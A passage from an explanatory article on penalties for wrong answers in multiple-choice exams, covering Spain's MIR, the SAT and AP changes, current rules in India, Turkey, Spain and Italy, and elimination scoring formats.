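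The small effect that Akyol and colleagues found may not hold for science students. Their main estimates come from the social science track, with additional estimates for the language and Turkish–mathematics tracks. They don't cover science students, who belong to the quantitative track, where Atwater and Saygin found the clearest gap. The harm to women applying for engineering or medicine could therefore be larger than they estimated.

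### Fewer options on Spain's medical exam

Medical graduates in Spain take a national exam, the MIR, to get a training post in a specialty. It counts for 90% of their final score, and university grades make up the rest. Candidates choose posts in order of rank until the posts run out.

In 2009–2013, the exam had 235 questions with five options each, as Rodríguez-Díez, Alegre and colleagues (2016), in *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, describe. In 2015 the number of options fell from five to four. A right answer earned 3 marks and a wrong one lost 1, which is the same as a penalty of a third of a point when a right answer earns 1. That was harsher than formula scoring for five options, and exactly matches it for four. The average result of a blind guess rose from

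1/5 × 3 − 4/5 × 1 = −0.2 marks

to

1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0

The answering threshold was 25% in both cases. With five options, a candidate's best guess could have as little as a 20% chance of being right, and leaving a blank was then the better choice. With four options, the best guess had at least a 25% chance, so leaving a blank was never better, as is always true under formula scoring.

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited* (Diez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues, 2026) compared the exams before and after the change. Women in Academia Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024) summarizes an earlier version of the study. Candidates answered nine more questions on average in 2015 than in 2014. Men and women left similar numbers of questions blank on average, but women skipped more than men in the upper half of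 the ranking, and men skipped more than women in the bottom fifth.

Reducing the number of options put men and women on an equal footing among candidates who answered most of the questions. Because the top posts go to high scorers, Diez-Rituerto and colleagues see this as a reason to reduce or abolish penalties. Their comparison covers a real exam with careers at stake, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty as cleanly as Chile's reform does, because removing an option also makes a question easier and the two exams had different questions.

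### How much blanks matter to Spain's top candidates

Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020), in *Gender Gap and Multiple Choice Exams in Public Selection Processes*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same exam. They analysed the results of 11,695 candidates in 2019, when the exam had by then changed to 225 questions with four options each. After accounting for other differences, women left only 0.82 more questions blank than men. About 30% of women and 36% of men answered everything. Schools that prepare candidates for the MIR strongly advise them not to skip questions, and Conde-Ruiz and colleagues think this training explains why the gap is so much smaller than in earlier research.

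The gap in blanks was wider among the strongest tenth of candidates, and so was the gap in marks:

| Average, strongest tenth in 2019 | Right | Wrong | Blank | Marks (3 × right − wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 152.8 | 65.8 | 6.4 | 392.5 |
| Women | 149.2 | 67.0 | 8.7 | 380.6 |

The women left 2.3 more blanks than the men and scored about 12 marks lower. Answering those extra questions would have gained them only 7 marks if every answer had been right, and about 2 if half had been. Blanks therefore explain at most part of the difference, and probably a small part.

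Conde-Ruiz and colleagues find no reason to question the penalty, though they acknowledge that they can't observe the same exam without one. Even a small difference can have large consequences, however. Sunyer estimates that in 2022 the highest-scoring women fell 500 to 600 places behind men with the same university grades. That was about the distance between cardiology, the third specialty to fill up, and ophthalmology, the sixth.

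Competition again seems to explain some of the gender gap that the penalty doesn't. In *Gender Gaps in Access to Medical Intern Positions*, Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues examined about four decades of MIR results, during which the number of posts per candidate varied widely. Sunyer reports their estimates that, compared with years of low competition, women's scores relative to men's were 0.04 standard deviations lower in years of moderate competition, 0.09 lower in years of high competition and 0.14 lower in years of very high competition. Women left more questions blank in competitive years, but they also made more mistakes, which abolishing the penalty wouldn't prevent.

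Sunyer's research on people who retook the exam suggests that pressure also directly affects how many questions candidates leave blank. Candidates just below the pass mark were more likely to retake the exam than otherwise similar candidates just above it, so comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the effect of retaking. Men and women reduced their mistakes by similar amounts the second time, but women left more questions blank and so improved less.

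### Why the policy conclusions differ

The Chilean results support abolishing the penalty, while Akyol and colleagues want to keep it, but their estimates of the harm to women are similar. Abolition in Chile narrowed the gender gap in scores by 13%, and Akyol and colleagues attribute about 10% of men's over-representation among top scorers to attitudes to risk. These are different measures, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence, but both suggest that the penalty causes a small share of the gap.

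The disagreement is mostly about what to compare that share with. Coffman and Klinowski asked whether penalties put women at a disadvantage. If they do, and an exam authority can fix this by changing one line of the instructions, even 13% justifies the change. Akyol and colleagues asked whether the disadvantage outweighs the gain in accuracy. Less accurate scores also harm people, including able women who lose their places to lucky guessers, but this harm falls on both sexes, so comparing men's and women's average scores doesn't reveal it.

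Chile's reform shows what happened when a whole country stopped penalizing wrong answers, including any effects of anxiety or confusion that a model would leave out, but other changes happened at the same time. The Turkish simulation changes only the penalty, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about how students decide whether to answer. The case for the penalty in Turkey rests on accuracy, and a change in Chile's gender gap is little evidence about accuracy.

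An exam authority deciding whether to penalize wrong answers would need to know how often its own candidates skip questions. When candidates train for years under the penalty and rarely skip questions, as in Spain, it does little harm to women but also prevents few lucky guesses. Both effects are larger when many candidates leave questions blank.

Sunyer looks for a way to remove the bias while keeping the accuracy. The options include abolishing the penalty, giving the MIR less weight in the final score, and matching the number of medical graduates more closely to the number of posts to reduce competition. Sunyer also suggests telling candidates that they start with full marks and can only lose them, the wording that reduced blanks in the Balearic experiment. It didn't raise scores there, and nobody has yet shown that it would narrow the gap between men and women on an exam like the MIR.

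## Why the College Board dropped the penalty from AP exams and the SAT

The College Board, an American non-profit, owns two of the best-known exams that used formula scoring. It stopped deducting marks for wrong answers on its Advanced Placement (AP) exams in May 2011 and on the SAT university entrance exam in March 2016. Some papers date the SAT change to 2014, when the College Board announced it. The College Board gave a technical reason for the AP change and said it changed the SAT because it wanted students to answer every question.

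### The AP exams

High-school students take AP exams at the end of college-level courses. Each exam has a multiple-choice section and a free-response section, which together give a final score from 1 to 5.

The College Board announced the new scoring in August 2010. According to the announcement, which Diamond Bar High School in California reposted as *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, research had confirmed that formula scoring and number-right scoring were both valid. But the AP programme had grown, and the College Board needed more versions of each exam for students around the world. Keeping those versions equally difficult took special procedures because free-response questions carried so much weight. Number-right scoring would "streamline" this work. College Board representative Jennifer Topiel said the change would make it easier to compare the difficulty of different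 versions (quoted in Nicholson, 2010, *College Board changes scoring of AP exams*).

Topiel told The Black and White, a school newspaper, that the new rule allowed for a fairer test, although the announcement did not call the penalty inaccurate or unfair. One student told the paper that she had always left a question blank when she didn't know the answer.

The College Board also promised that the exams would become neither easier nor harder. An answer sheet with wrong answers gets a higher total without the penalty, so the College Board had to adjust how it converted totals to final scores. In a revised worksheet for a past English exam, College Board (2010) changed the ranges of multiple-choice scores but kept the percentages of students who got each final score.

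### How blanks complicate the matching of versions

Equating is the statistical matching of exam versions. College Board's *SAT Student Guide* describes it as a way to ensure that scores mean the same thing no matter which version a student takes. Equating adjusts for differences in difficulty, as Kolen (2025) explains in a teaching module, but it can't make up for differences in content.

Suppose students average 40 points on one version of an exam and a different group averages 37 on another. Either the second version is harder or the second group knows less. To find out which, examiners can include some of the same questions in both versions. If the two groups do equally well on the shared questions, they are probably equally able and the second version is probably about 3 points harder, so the examiners add about 3 points to its scores.

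This works well if scores depend only on what students know and how hard the questions are. Under a penalty, they also depend on how willing students are to answer when unsure. The College Board didn't publish a worked example of the problem, but an invented one shows how it can arise:

1. Two equally hard versions have 60 five-option questions each, and 20 of the questions are the same. Two equally knowledgeable groups take one version each, but the second group is more cautious.
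2. On the shared questions, students mostly either know the answer or have no idea. Caution hardly affects their average scores there, so the examiners correctly conclude that the groups are equally able.
3. Each version also has 10 other questions that a typical student can narrow down to three options. The first group answers them and gains about 1.7 points on average (10 × 1/6). The second group skips them and gains nothing.
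4. The examiners now see two equally able groups whose averages differ by 1.7 points. They conclude that the second version is harder and add 1.7 points to every score on it.
5. The cautious students get back what they lost, but a bold student who took the second version gets 1.7 points too many.

If everyone answers every question, the groups get the same average and the examiners make no adjustment. Number-right scoring gives students a reason to answer every question, though it can't force them to.

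Blanks also make it harder to measure how difficult a single question is. Suppose 500 of 1,000 students answer a question correctly, 300 answer it wrongly and 200 leave it blank. The share who got it right is 50% if examiners count blanks as wrong, 62.5% if they ignore blanks, and 54% if they treat blanks as random guesses among five options. Examiners can't tell from any of these figures how the 200 would have done if they had answered.

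It isn't clear how much this mattered in practice. *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores* (Angoff and Schrader, 1981) compared tests given under the two kinds of directions, using the SAT's verbal section, a chemistry test and the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools. Formula scores were directly comparable whichever directions students had followed. This suggests that omissions did not change average formula scores much, and so shouldn't have disturbed equating much either. The result also meant that an exam board could change the directions without seriously disrupting its score scale. The College Board's argument makes sense as a matter of convenience, but there is little public evidence that the penalty had left AP versions badly matched.

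### The SAT redesign

The old SAT used formula scoring, which deducted a quarter point for each wrong answer on five-option questions. On 5 March 2014 the College Board announced it would remove this deduction as part of a much larger redesign, which it described in *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015).

| | Old SAT | SAT from March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong multiple-choice answer | −1/4 point | 0 |
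| Options per multiple-choice question | 5 | 4 |
| Reading | 67 questions, 70 minutes | 52 questions, 65 minutes |
| Mathematics | 54 questions, 70 minutes | 58 questions, 80 minutes |
| Essay | Required | Optional |
| Total score | 600–2400 | 400–1600 |
| Share of total from mathematics | One third | One half |

The College Board also dropped obscure vocabulary and concentrated the mathematics section on fewer topics.

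The College Board said it adopted number-right scoring so that students would give their best answer to every question instead of worrying about losing marks. It also wanted to make the test more straightforward, help students use their time efficiently, and remove test-taking strategies unrelated to the skills it measured. The Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* reports that the College Board's president, David Coleman, presented the redesign partly as a response to the belief that expensive tutoring gave some students an advantage.

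Cutting the number of options from five to four may also have mattered. The College Board would have had to raise the deduction to a third of a point to keep a blind guess worth zero on average, and that would have been hard to present as a simplification.

Students already had good reason to give their best answer under the old rule, because a guess gained points on average once they could rule out one option. *Creating a Lenin-style democracy* (Gelman, 2014) passes on an argument by Mark Palko, who called the right strategy "embarrassingly simple". He was objecting to a New York Times Magazine article that said the deduction required a time-consuming analysis of risk.

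Students could only follow the strategy of informed guessing if someone explained it to them. In *Revising the SAT To Make It Even Worse*, the sociologist James Loewen (2014) quotes an official guide that told students to guess "as a last resort" if they could eliminate an option, and said only that this "may" raise their scores. The College Board could have fixed this advice and kept the deduction, but "answer every question" is simpler, and students can follow it without judging how much they know.

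### Competition with the ACT

Many observers instead attributed the changes to competition from the ACT, an entrance exam that had never been as prestigious as the SAT but was gaining ground on it and had no penalty for wrong answers. *The real reason behind the SAT revamp* (Zillman, 2014), published the day after the announcement, called the redesign "a calculated business move". It quoted Bob Schaeffer of the National Center for Fair and Open Testing (FairTest), a group critical of standardized tests, who said that anyone who wanted to see the new SAT should look at the ACT. Loewen also attributed the changes to the market. Seppy Basili, a vice president of the test-preparation company Kaplan, told The Christian Science Monitor (*College Board changes SAT to look a lot more like ACT*) that the ACT had done all these things for decades.

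The figures that Zillman gives show how quickly the ACT had caught up:

| Year | SAT test-takers | ACT test-takers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,260,278 | Just over 1 million |
| 2012 | 1,664,479 | 1,666,017 |
| 2013 | About 4,000 fewer than in 2012 | 1,799,243 |

The College Board used the new rule in its marketing. In a 2015 flyer comparing the new SAT with the ACT, it listed "No guessing penalty" among the test features.

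Competition with the ACT probably explains the SAT's redesign as a whole better than it explains the end of the penalty. Zillman attributes much of the ACT's growth to contracts under which 13 states gave the exam to public high-school students, compared with three for the SAT. States liked the ACT's close connection to the school curriculum, and the SAT's quarter-point deduction probably decided few of those contracts. Bellwether's *Five Thoughts On The New SAT* (2014) argues that the College Board was responding mainly to the Common Core, a set of national school standards that Coleman had helped to write, rather than to the ACT. The College Board had already dropped the penalty from its AP exams, which didn't compete with the ACT for college applicants.

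Howard Wainer, a statistician who had spent 21 years at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the College Board's main contractor for the SAT, offers a third theory in Chance's *Musing About Changes in the SAT*. He suspected that the new scoring was partly meant to distract from the College Board's retreat from the writing section it had added in 2005, which hadn't worked as hoped. Wainer recalls that when Dartmouth first admitted women, it changed its mascot at the same time, and alumni were so angry about the mascot that they hardly noticed the women. Dartmouth's president is said to have advised Yale, which was about to admit women, to "get rid of the bulldog", its mascot. Wainer offers his theory about the SAT only as a plausible guess.

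### Would the scores become noisier?

Wainer expected the new rule to make SAT scores slightly less accurate, because it would encourage random guesses that add "no information to the score, just noise". Walt Hickey made the same criticism in a FiveThirtyEight article that EdSurge quotes.

They were right about the direction, but the size of the effect depends on how many questions students had been leaving blank. According to *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (Math with Bad Drawings, 2014), the typical student answered 24 out of every 25, a figure that led the blogger to abandon a scathing essay against the change. On the old 67-question reading section, that makes about 2.7 blanks. If a student filled them all in at random, luck would typically move the score up or down by about 0.65 points. A section of that length might already have a typical error of around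 3.5 points, and the extra guesses would raise this to about 3.56.

Wainer also expected a small effect, because formula scores and number-right scores correlate almost perfectly. In experiments where formula scoring clearly improved reliability, students left far more questions blank than this.

But if students left so few blanks, the College Board's own reason for the change is weaker too. Dropping the penalty couldn't do much to encourage students to answer every question when most of them nearly did already.

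### Would blind guessers overtake students who know more?

Loewen's main objection was about fairness. He imagines a student, Ernie, who marks "B" for all 100 questions on a five-option test without reading them. Another student, Suzie, reads slowly and answers only 15 questions, but gets them all right. Under the old rule, Ernie would expect to score zero and Suzie would get 15. Under the new rule, Ernie would expect 20 and overtake her. With four options per question, as on the redesigned SAT, he would expect 25.

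Few real students were much like Suzie. According to College Board's *Test Characteristics of the SAT* (2011), at least 96% of students got through three-quarters of a reading section in 2010. Each section had 18 to 25 questions, and students failed to reach an average of 0.2 to 1.1 of them, depending on the section and version. These figures don't count questions that students reached but skipped.

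The few students who did run out of time could lose more under the new rule. Someone who doesn't reach six four-option questions now scores 1.5 points lower, on average, than an equally able student who fills in random answers in the last few seconds. A commenter on Gelman's *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026) calls this "an effective penalty for leaving a blank answer".

Loewen predicted that the students who did not guess would disproportionately be black, female, rural or poor, because they were less likely to get coaching and less inclined to believe advice to fill in answers blindly. He had seen ACT results from Mississippi in the 1980s in which about 7% of white students and 13% of black students scored below what random answers would earn. The most likely explanation is that they ran out of time and left the remaining questions blank.

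The best evidence for his prediction comes from the GRE, the graduate-school exam that had dropped its penalty in the 1980s. *Characteristics of Examinees Who Leave Questions Unanswered on the GRE General Test* (Grandy, 1987), an ETS study of the October 1984 exam, found that some people left questions blank even though the instructions told them to guess when they couldn't answer. Leaving blanks was most common among women, non-white test-takers (particularly black test-takers), people from less educated families, older people, and those with lower scores. It was also common among people who had taken the GRE before, under the old instructions. Many of those who left blanks said they had read or heard instructions not to guess.

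This doesn't show that the penalty had been better for these groups, since cautious people lose marks under it too. Suppose a student can narrow a five-option question down to three options, and both rules are put on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Under formula scoring a blank is worth 0.2, so a student who leaves the question blank instead of guessing loses 0.13 points on average. Under number-right scoring a blank is worth nothing, and the student loses 0.33. Dropping the penalty therefore narrows the gap between cautious and bold students on such questions only if it removes more than 60% of the difference in how many they leave blank. In Chile, the difference in blanks between women and men fell by 70%, and the gap in scores narrowed.

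The result for the SAT depends on how well the College Board explained the change to students. The SAT had advantages over the GRE in 1984, because students already knew the ACT's no-penalty rule and could practise the new test for free on Khan Academy. The College Board's *SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2017) lists "No Penalty for Guessing" as one of eight key features of the new exams. Some of the confusion on the GRE came from old instructions, and that should fade as new students replace those who learned the old rule.

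### No public study of the effect

Neither the College Board nor ETS appears to have published a study comparing how many questions students left blank, or how different groups scored, before and after either change. The College Board's *One Year Since First Administration in March 2016* (2017) reported a survey of 94,362 students, in which 59% of those who had taken the old SAT found the new one easier, but it gave no figures on blanks. The Connecticut State Department of Education's *SAT Suite of Assessments Administration Report* gives completion rates for 37,688 eleventh-graders who took the SAT at school in spring 2019. These students were all from one state, so their results aren't comparable with national figures for students who had mostly chosen to take the old test.

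Even good figures on blank answers would be hard to interpret, because the test changed in other ways too. Students had more time per question, up from about 63 to 75 seconds in reading and from 78 to 83 seconds in mathematics, so they might have left fewer questions blank under any scoring rule. They also had a better chance of guessing right, with four options instead of five.

An analysis of men's and women's scores by Compass Prep, a test-preparation company, has the same problem. Among students graduating in 2015, who took the old SAT, men were 1.31 times as likely as women to score in roughly the top 6%. Among those graduating in 2017, most of whom took the new test, men were 1.45 times as likely. Dropping the penalty may have contributed to this increase, but so may other changes in the redesign, which gave more weight to mathematics, where men's advantage was largest, and removed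 the essay, on which women did better, from the writing score.

In mathematics, men's advantage at the top shrank. In writing, women had led at the top, but men now had a small advantage, while reading changed little. The College Board had dropped the penalty in all three subjects, so the scoring rule alone can't easily explain why the gaps moved in different directions. Compass Prep suggests that the new mathematics questions were closer to schoolwork, in which girls tend to get better grades.

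The College Board could have separated these effects by giving the new questions to two randomly chosen groups and applying the deduction to only one. If it ran such a trial, it has not published the results.

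## Which entrance and licensing exams penalize wrong answers today

The College Board's exams no longer deduct marks for wrong answers, but many large exams outside the United States still do, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, Turkey's university entrance exam and Spain's exam for specialist medical training. The medical licensing exams in the United States and the United Kingdom have no penalty. In 2026, most penalties on multiple-choice questions are at the formula-scoring level of 1/(C−1) or a little below it.

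### The rules in 2026

Students applying to India's top engineering colleges first take the Joint Entrance Examination (JEE) Main. According to the National Testing Agency's *Information Bulletin* (2025), the 2026 engineering paper has 60 multiple-choice questions and 15 that ask for a whole number. Both kinds give 4 marks for a right answer and deduct 1 for a wrong one. The medical entrance exam, NEET, has 180 questions and uses the same marking scheme. NDTV and Careers360 report that the scheme also applied in the June 2026 NEET re-exam, which had more than 2 million applicants.

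GATE, an exam for postgraduate study in engineering and science, deducts a third of a question's value for a wrong answer to an ordinary multiple-choice question, according to IIT Kanpur's *GATE-2026*. It deducts nothing for wrong answers to questions that ask for a number or may have several correct options.

Turkey has replaced the ÖSS with the YKS but kept the same penalty. Each question has five options, and the national testing centre, ÖSYM (2026), subtracts a quarter of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones.

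Spain's next specialist training exam, on 23 January 2027, has 200 four-option questions, with 3 marks for a right answer and 1 deducted for a wrong one (BOE, 2026). The health ministry used an equivalent rule in an October 2026 test for the title of family doctor (Ministerio de Sanidad, 2026). But in a recent exam for state medical officers, which also had four options per question, it deducted only a quarter of a point for a wrong answer (Ministerio de Sanidad, *Cuerpo de Médicos Titulares*).

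The United States Medical Licensing Examination deducts nothing for wrong answers. Neither does the Applied Knowledge Test, which UK medical students have had to pass since the 2024–25 academic year, or the UCAT, the admissions test for most UK medical schools.

The table compares each exam's answering threshold with the chance rate, 1/C, which is how often a blind guess succeeds. A blank answer scores zero on every exam.

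| Exam | Options | Right | Wrong | Blank | Answering threshold | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | Varies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Varies |
| UK Applied Knowledge Test | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Italian medical exams, multiple choice | Up to 5 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 9% | 20% or more |
| JEE Main, multiple choice | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 20% | 25% |
| NEET | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 20% | 25% |
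| Spain, state medical officers | 4 | 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 20% | 25% |
| Turkey, YKS | 5 | 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| GATE, multiple choice | 4 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Spain, specialist training | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Spain, family doctor title | 4 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| GATE, numerical answer | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Near 0% |
| Italian medical exams, fill-in | None | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 9% | Near 0% |
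| JEE Main, numerical answer | None | 4 | −1 | 0 | 20% | Near 0% |

A blind guess gains nothing on average when the threshold equals the chance rate, as it does in Turkey's exam, GATE's ordinary multiple-choice questions and two of the Spanish exams. When the threshold is lower, a blind guess gains marks on average. Someone who guessed on all 180 NEET questions would expect 45 right and 135 wrong, for 45 marks out of 720.

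No multiple-choice exam in the table has a threshold above the chance rate. Spain's specialist exam did until 2015, when it went from five answer options to four.

The numerical questions in JEE Main and the fill-in questions in Italy have thresholds above the chance rate. Formula scoring doesn't justify deducting marks on such questions, and GATE's organizers don't deduct any. In JEE Main and Italy, the deduction mainly penalizes miscalculations and bad hunches.

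### What a candidate should do after ruling out one option

On a four-option question, a candidate who correctly rules out one option has a one in three chance of picking the right answer from the rest. If a right answer is worth 1 point, the average gains are:

| Deduction, four options | Blind guess | One option ruled out | Two options ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
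| 1/4 (NEET, JEE Main) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 1/3 (GATE, Spain's specialist exam) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The candidate should answer under every rule. The same is true in Turkey, where a guess is worth about 0.06 points on average after ruling out one of five options. On Spain's specialist exam before 2015, a guess was worth zero on average after ruling out one of five options, so candidates had to rule out two to gain from guessing.

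The difference between a penalty of a quarter and a third of a question's marks can still affect whether candidates answer. A candidate who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains breaks even at a 33% chance of being right under the NEET rule and 40% under the GATE rule. After ruling out one of four options, this candidate has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, and so would be indifferent between answering and leaving a blank on NEET but would leave a blank on GATE.

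Numerical questions have no options to rule out, but a similar calculation applies. A JEE Main candidate torn between two equally plausible answers should enter one of them. With five, the candidate would break even on average.

JEE Main's tie-breaking rules add a small further penalty for wrong answers. If candidates have the same total and the same scores in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the National Testing Agency favours the one with fewer wrong answers relative to right ones. A candidate with 50 right answers and no wrong ones has 200 marks, as does one with 53 right and 12 wrong. If their subject scores also match, the first candidate ranks higher despite having fewer right answers. Such ties are too rare to justify skipping a question that is otherwise worth answering.

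### Italy reduces its deduction

Italy made the clearest recent change to a penalty when it abolished its entrance test for medicine, dentistry and veterinary medicine in 2025. Students now take university courses during a "filter semester" and then sit exams that decide who may continue, according to a dossier from the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament. Each exam lasts 45 minutes and has 15 multiple-choice and 16 fill-in questions (VareseNews, 2025).

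The original rules, from May 2025, deducted 0.25 points for a wrong answer. The Ministero dell'Università e della Ricerca's *Decreto Ministeriale n. 557* (2025) cut this to 0.10 points on 4 August, before any student had taken the exams. The change lowered the answering threshold, the chance of being right above which answering raises a student's expected score, from 20% to 9%.

The smaller deduction also made the exams easier to pass. A student with 20 right answers and 11 wrong ones would have scored 17.25 under the original rule, just below the usual Italian pass mark of 18 out of 30. Under the new rule, the same answers score 18.9. On the fill-in questions, students now gain points on average by writing an answer with only a 15% chance of being right, whereas they would have lost points under the original rule.

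The 0.10-point deduction probably still applies in 2026–27. The Ministero dell'Università e della Ricerca's *Decreto Ministeriale n. 941* (2026) lists the 2025 change among the measures it builds on, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the decree essentially keeps the previous year's structure. The first exams under the decree are due on 10 December 2026.

### Why Belgian universities chose different rules

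Exam bulletins mostly list the marks for right and wrong answers without explaining the reasons for them. Universities in Dutch-speaking Belgium have debated those reasons more openly, and an undated teaching guide from the University of Antwerp summarizes the debate.

The main argument for dropping the penalty is that it disadvantages students who are reluctant to guess. Ghent University therefore stopped deducting marks and raised the pass mark instead. On an exam with 40 four-option questions, a student who knows nothing can expect to get 10 right by guessing. The pass mark is those 10 plus half of the remaining 30, which makes 25 instead of 20. According to the guide, experienced students usually find this system clearer.

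Another university, KU Leuven, objected that Ghent's system encourages students to guess even when they have no idea. It developed a test on which students mark each option as possible or impossible. Chile dropped its penalty on the recommendation of an outside audit.

The two pass marks are meant to be equally demanding, and they are for a student who guesses at every question they don't know. But suppose a student knows exactly 20 of the 40 answers and nothing about the rest. With formula scoring and a pass mark of 20, this student is certain to pass by answering those 20 and leaving the rest blank. With number-right scoring and a pass mark of 25, the student must also guess at least 5 of the other 20 correctly, which happens about 59% of the time. Raising the pass mark removes the disadvantage of being cautious, but it makes students near the boundary depend more on luck.

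It also makes leaving blanks hurt more for students who don't follow the advice to answer everything. Someone who knows 22 answers and leaves 18 blank passes comfortably under formula scoring but fails under the Ghent rule. Ghent's system is therefore fair to cautious students only if they understand that they have to guess.

The Antwerp guide repeats the kind of advice that Davis criticized in 1967, telling students to answer under formula scoring only if they are "at least relatively certain". Students who follow this advice lose marks on average by skipping four-option questions where they are, say, 40% sure. Part of the harm that universities attribute to the penalty may come from advice like this, though better advice wouldn't help students who are afraid of losing marks.

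The guide doesn't recommend either system. It cites a 2013 review by Lesage, Valcke and Sabbe, who concluded that 50 years of research had not produced enough evidence to decide between them. They thought examiners could often improve a test more by writing clearer or additional questions than by correcting for guessing.

A very competitive exam may have another reason to keep a penalty, though I know of no bulletin that gives it.

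A penalty can reduce the number of ties. If NEET counted only right answers, its 180 questions would allow only 181 different totals. It instead gives 4 marks for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives zero for a blank, which makes 895 totals possible. The extra totals help to rank the 2 million people competing for places, but they arise only because people leave different numbers of blanks. Among candidates who know the same amount, the finer ranking partly reflects how willing each is to guess.

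### Should medical exams discourage guessing?

Aside from the role of luck, supporters of penalties in medical exams argue that a doctor who guesses wrongly can harm a patient, while one who recognizes what they don't know can look up the answer or ask a colleague. They consider leaving a question blank a professional skill, and say number-right scoring trains students to guess instead by rewarding them for answering everything.

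The argument supports some kind of penalty, but not the ones that medical exams use. On Spain's specialist exam, a candidate who is 30% sure of an answer should give it, but few people would want a doctor to choose a treatment with so little confidence. To discourage candidates from answering unless they are at least 75% sure, the ministry would have to deduct 9 marks for a wrong answer instead of 1. A single deduction is also the same for every error, whether the candidate has picked a fatal dose or misremembered the frequency of a rare disease.

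Blanks are also a poor measure of self-knowledge. In the Dutch experiments with a "don't know" option, scores partly reflected how willing medical students and radiology residents were to guess. A candidate may leave a question blank because they correctly judge that they don't know the answer, or because they lack confidence in what they do know.

Supporters could reply that an exam for doctors may reasonably take temperament into account because it also matters on the ward. That argument would require evidence that candidates who leave more blanks go on to make fewer dangerous mistakes. The Dutch studies compared test scores with other test scores and didn't follow anyone into practice. Caution can also harm patients, as when a doctor delays urgent treatment, and an exam that gives zero for every blank doesn't measure this harm.

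An examiner who wants to test whether doctors know their limits could ask them how sure they are and compare their confidence with their results. This would measure calibration separately from willingness to risk a mark, whereas a blank answer reflects both.

### Why the popularity of a rule is weak evidence

Millions of people take exams with penalties each year, but this doesn't show that penalties make scores more accurate. Exam authorities may keep a penalty because candidates have prepared for it, or because changing it would make results harder to compare with earlier years. Spain's health ministry deducts a third of a point for a wrong answer in one four-option exam and a quarter of a point in another, so it seems to have set the amounts more by convention than by calculation.

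Candidates can also respond very differently to the same rule in different exams. Brazil's entrance exam for graduate study in economics, the Anpec, gives 0.2 points for correctly judging a statement true or false and deducts 0.2 for a wrong answer. Like the penalty on Spain's specialist exam, this makes a blind guess worth zero on average. Varella Luna de Morais (2023), in *Gender and Risk Aversion in Competitive Settings*, found that between 2014 and 2020 men left an average of 45.9% of the exam unanswered and women 50.9%. On Spain's exam in 2019, about a third of candidates answered every question.

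Anpec candidates left many statements blank but still answered too many to maximize their scores, according to the model that Varella Luna de Morais used to estimate their chances of being right. That can happen when plausible but false statements mislead people, so that they judge correctly less than half the time. In a simulation where everyone answered every statement, women near the top of the ranking gained very little, and those lower down gained more. An exam authority that adopted Anpec's or Spain's rule therefore couldn't predict its effect until it saw how its own candidates responded.

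## Tests that give credit for partial knowledge and stated confidence

Under negative marking, a candidate torn between two options can guess or leave the question blank, and either way the examiner doesn't learn that the candidate had ruled out the other options. Since the 1950s, test designers have tried formats that let candidates cross out options they know to be wrong, divide their belief among the options, or state how sure they are. Some of these formats reduce blanks or make scores more consistent, but they are harder to explain and few examiners use them.

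A student answering a question with options A, B, C and D knows that C and D are wrong and thinks that A and B are equally likely to be right. Under formula scoring, picking A or B gains 1 mark or loses 1/3 of a mark with equal probability, for an average gain of 1/3 of a mark. A cautious student with the same knowledge might skip the question and get zero.

### Crossing out wrong options

Coombs, Milholland and Womer proposed elimination scoring in 1956. Students cross out the options they know are wrong instead of choosing the one they think is right. On a question with n options, they gain 1/(n−1) of a mark for each wrong option they cross out and lose 1 mark if they cross out the right answer.

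The student crosses out C and D and gets 2/3 of a mark for certain. Crossing out B as well would raise the total to 1 if A is right but lower it to 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 if B is right. If A and B seem equally likely, the average is 1/3, less than the certain 2/3, so the student should stop after two.

More generally, if an option has a probability q of being the right answer, crossing it out is worth

(1 − q)/(n − 1) − q

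marks on average. This is above zero only when q is below 1/n, so on a four-option question, students should cross out any option that they consider less than 25% likely to be right. Loss aversion still matters. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would cross out an option only if its chance of being right were below 14%.

This rule gives generous credit for partial knowledge. A student who could rule out exactly two of four options on every question would score 67%, compared with an average of 33% from guessing between the remaining two under formula scoring. An examiner who switched to this rule would have to raise the pass mark or write harder questions.

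Arnold and Arnold therefore devised a stricter version. On a question with n options, crossing out x wrong ones earns x/((n−x)(n−1)) marks, and any answer that crosses out the right option loses 1/(n−1). With four options, according to *Assessing engineering students with multiple choice exams*, crossing out one wrong option earns 1/9 of a mark, two earns 1/3 and all three earns 1, while crossing out the right option loses 1/3.

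The student now gets a certain 1/3 of a mark, exactly the average from guessing between A and B under formula scoring. That suits cautious people, who can take it instead of skipping the question. But the two choices are worth the same on average only when the remaining options are equally likely. If the student were 60% sure of A and 40% sure of B, picking A would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4/3, or about 0.47 marks, while keeping both options would still earn 0.33. Under this version, expressing doubt never raises the expected score, just as leaving a blank never does under formula scoring. In this example, a cautious student loses an average of 0.13 marks by keeping both options, compared with 0.47 by leaving the question blank.

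### Dividing belief among the options

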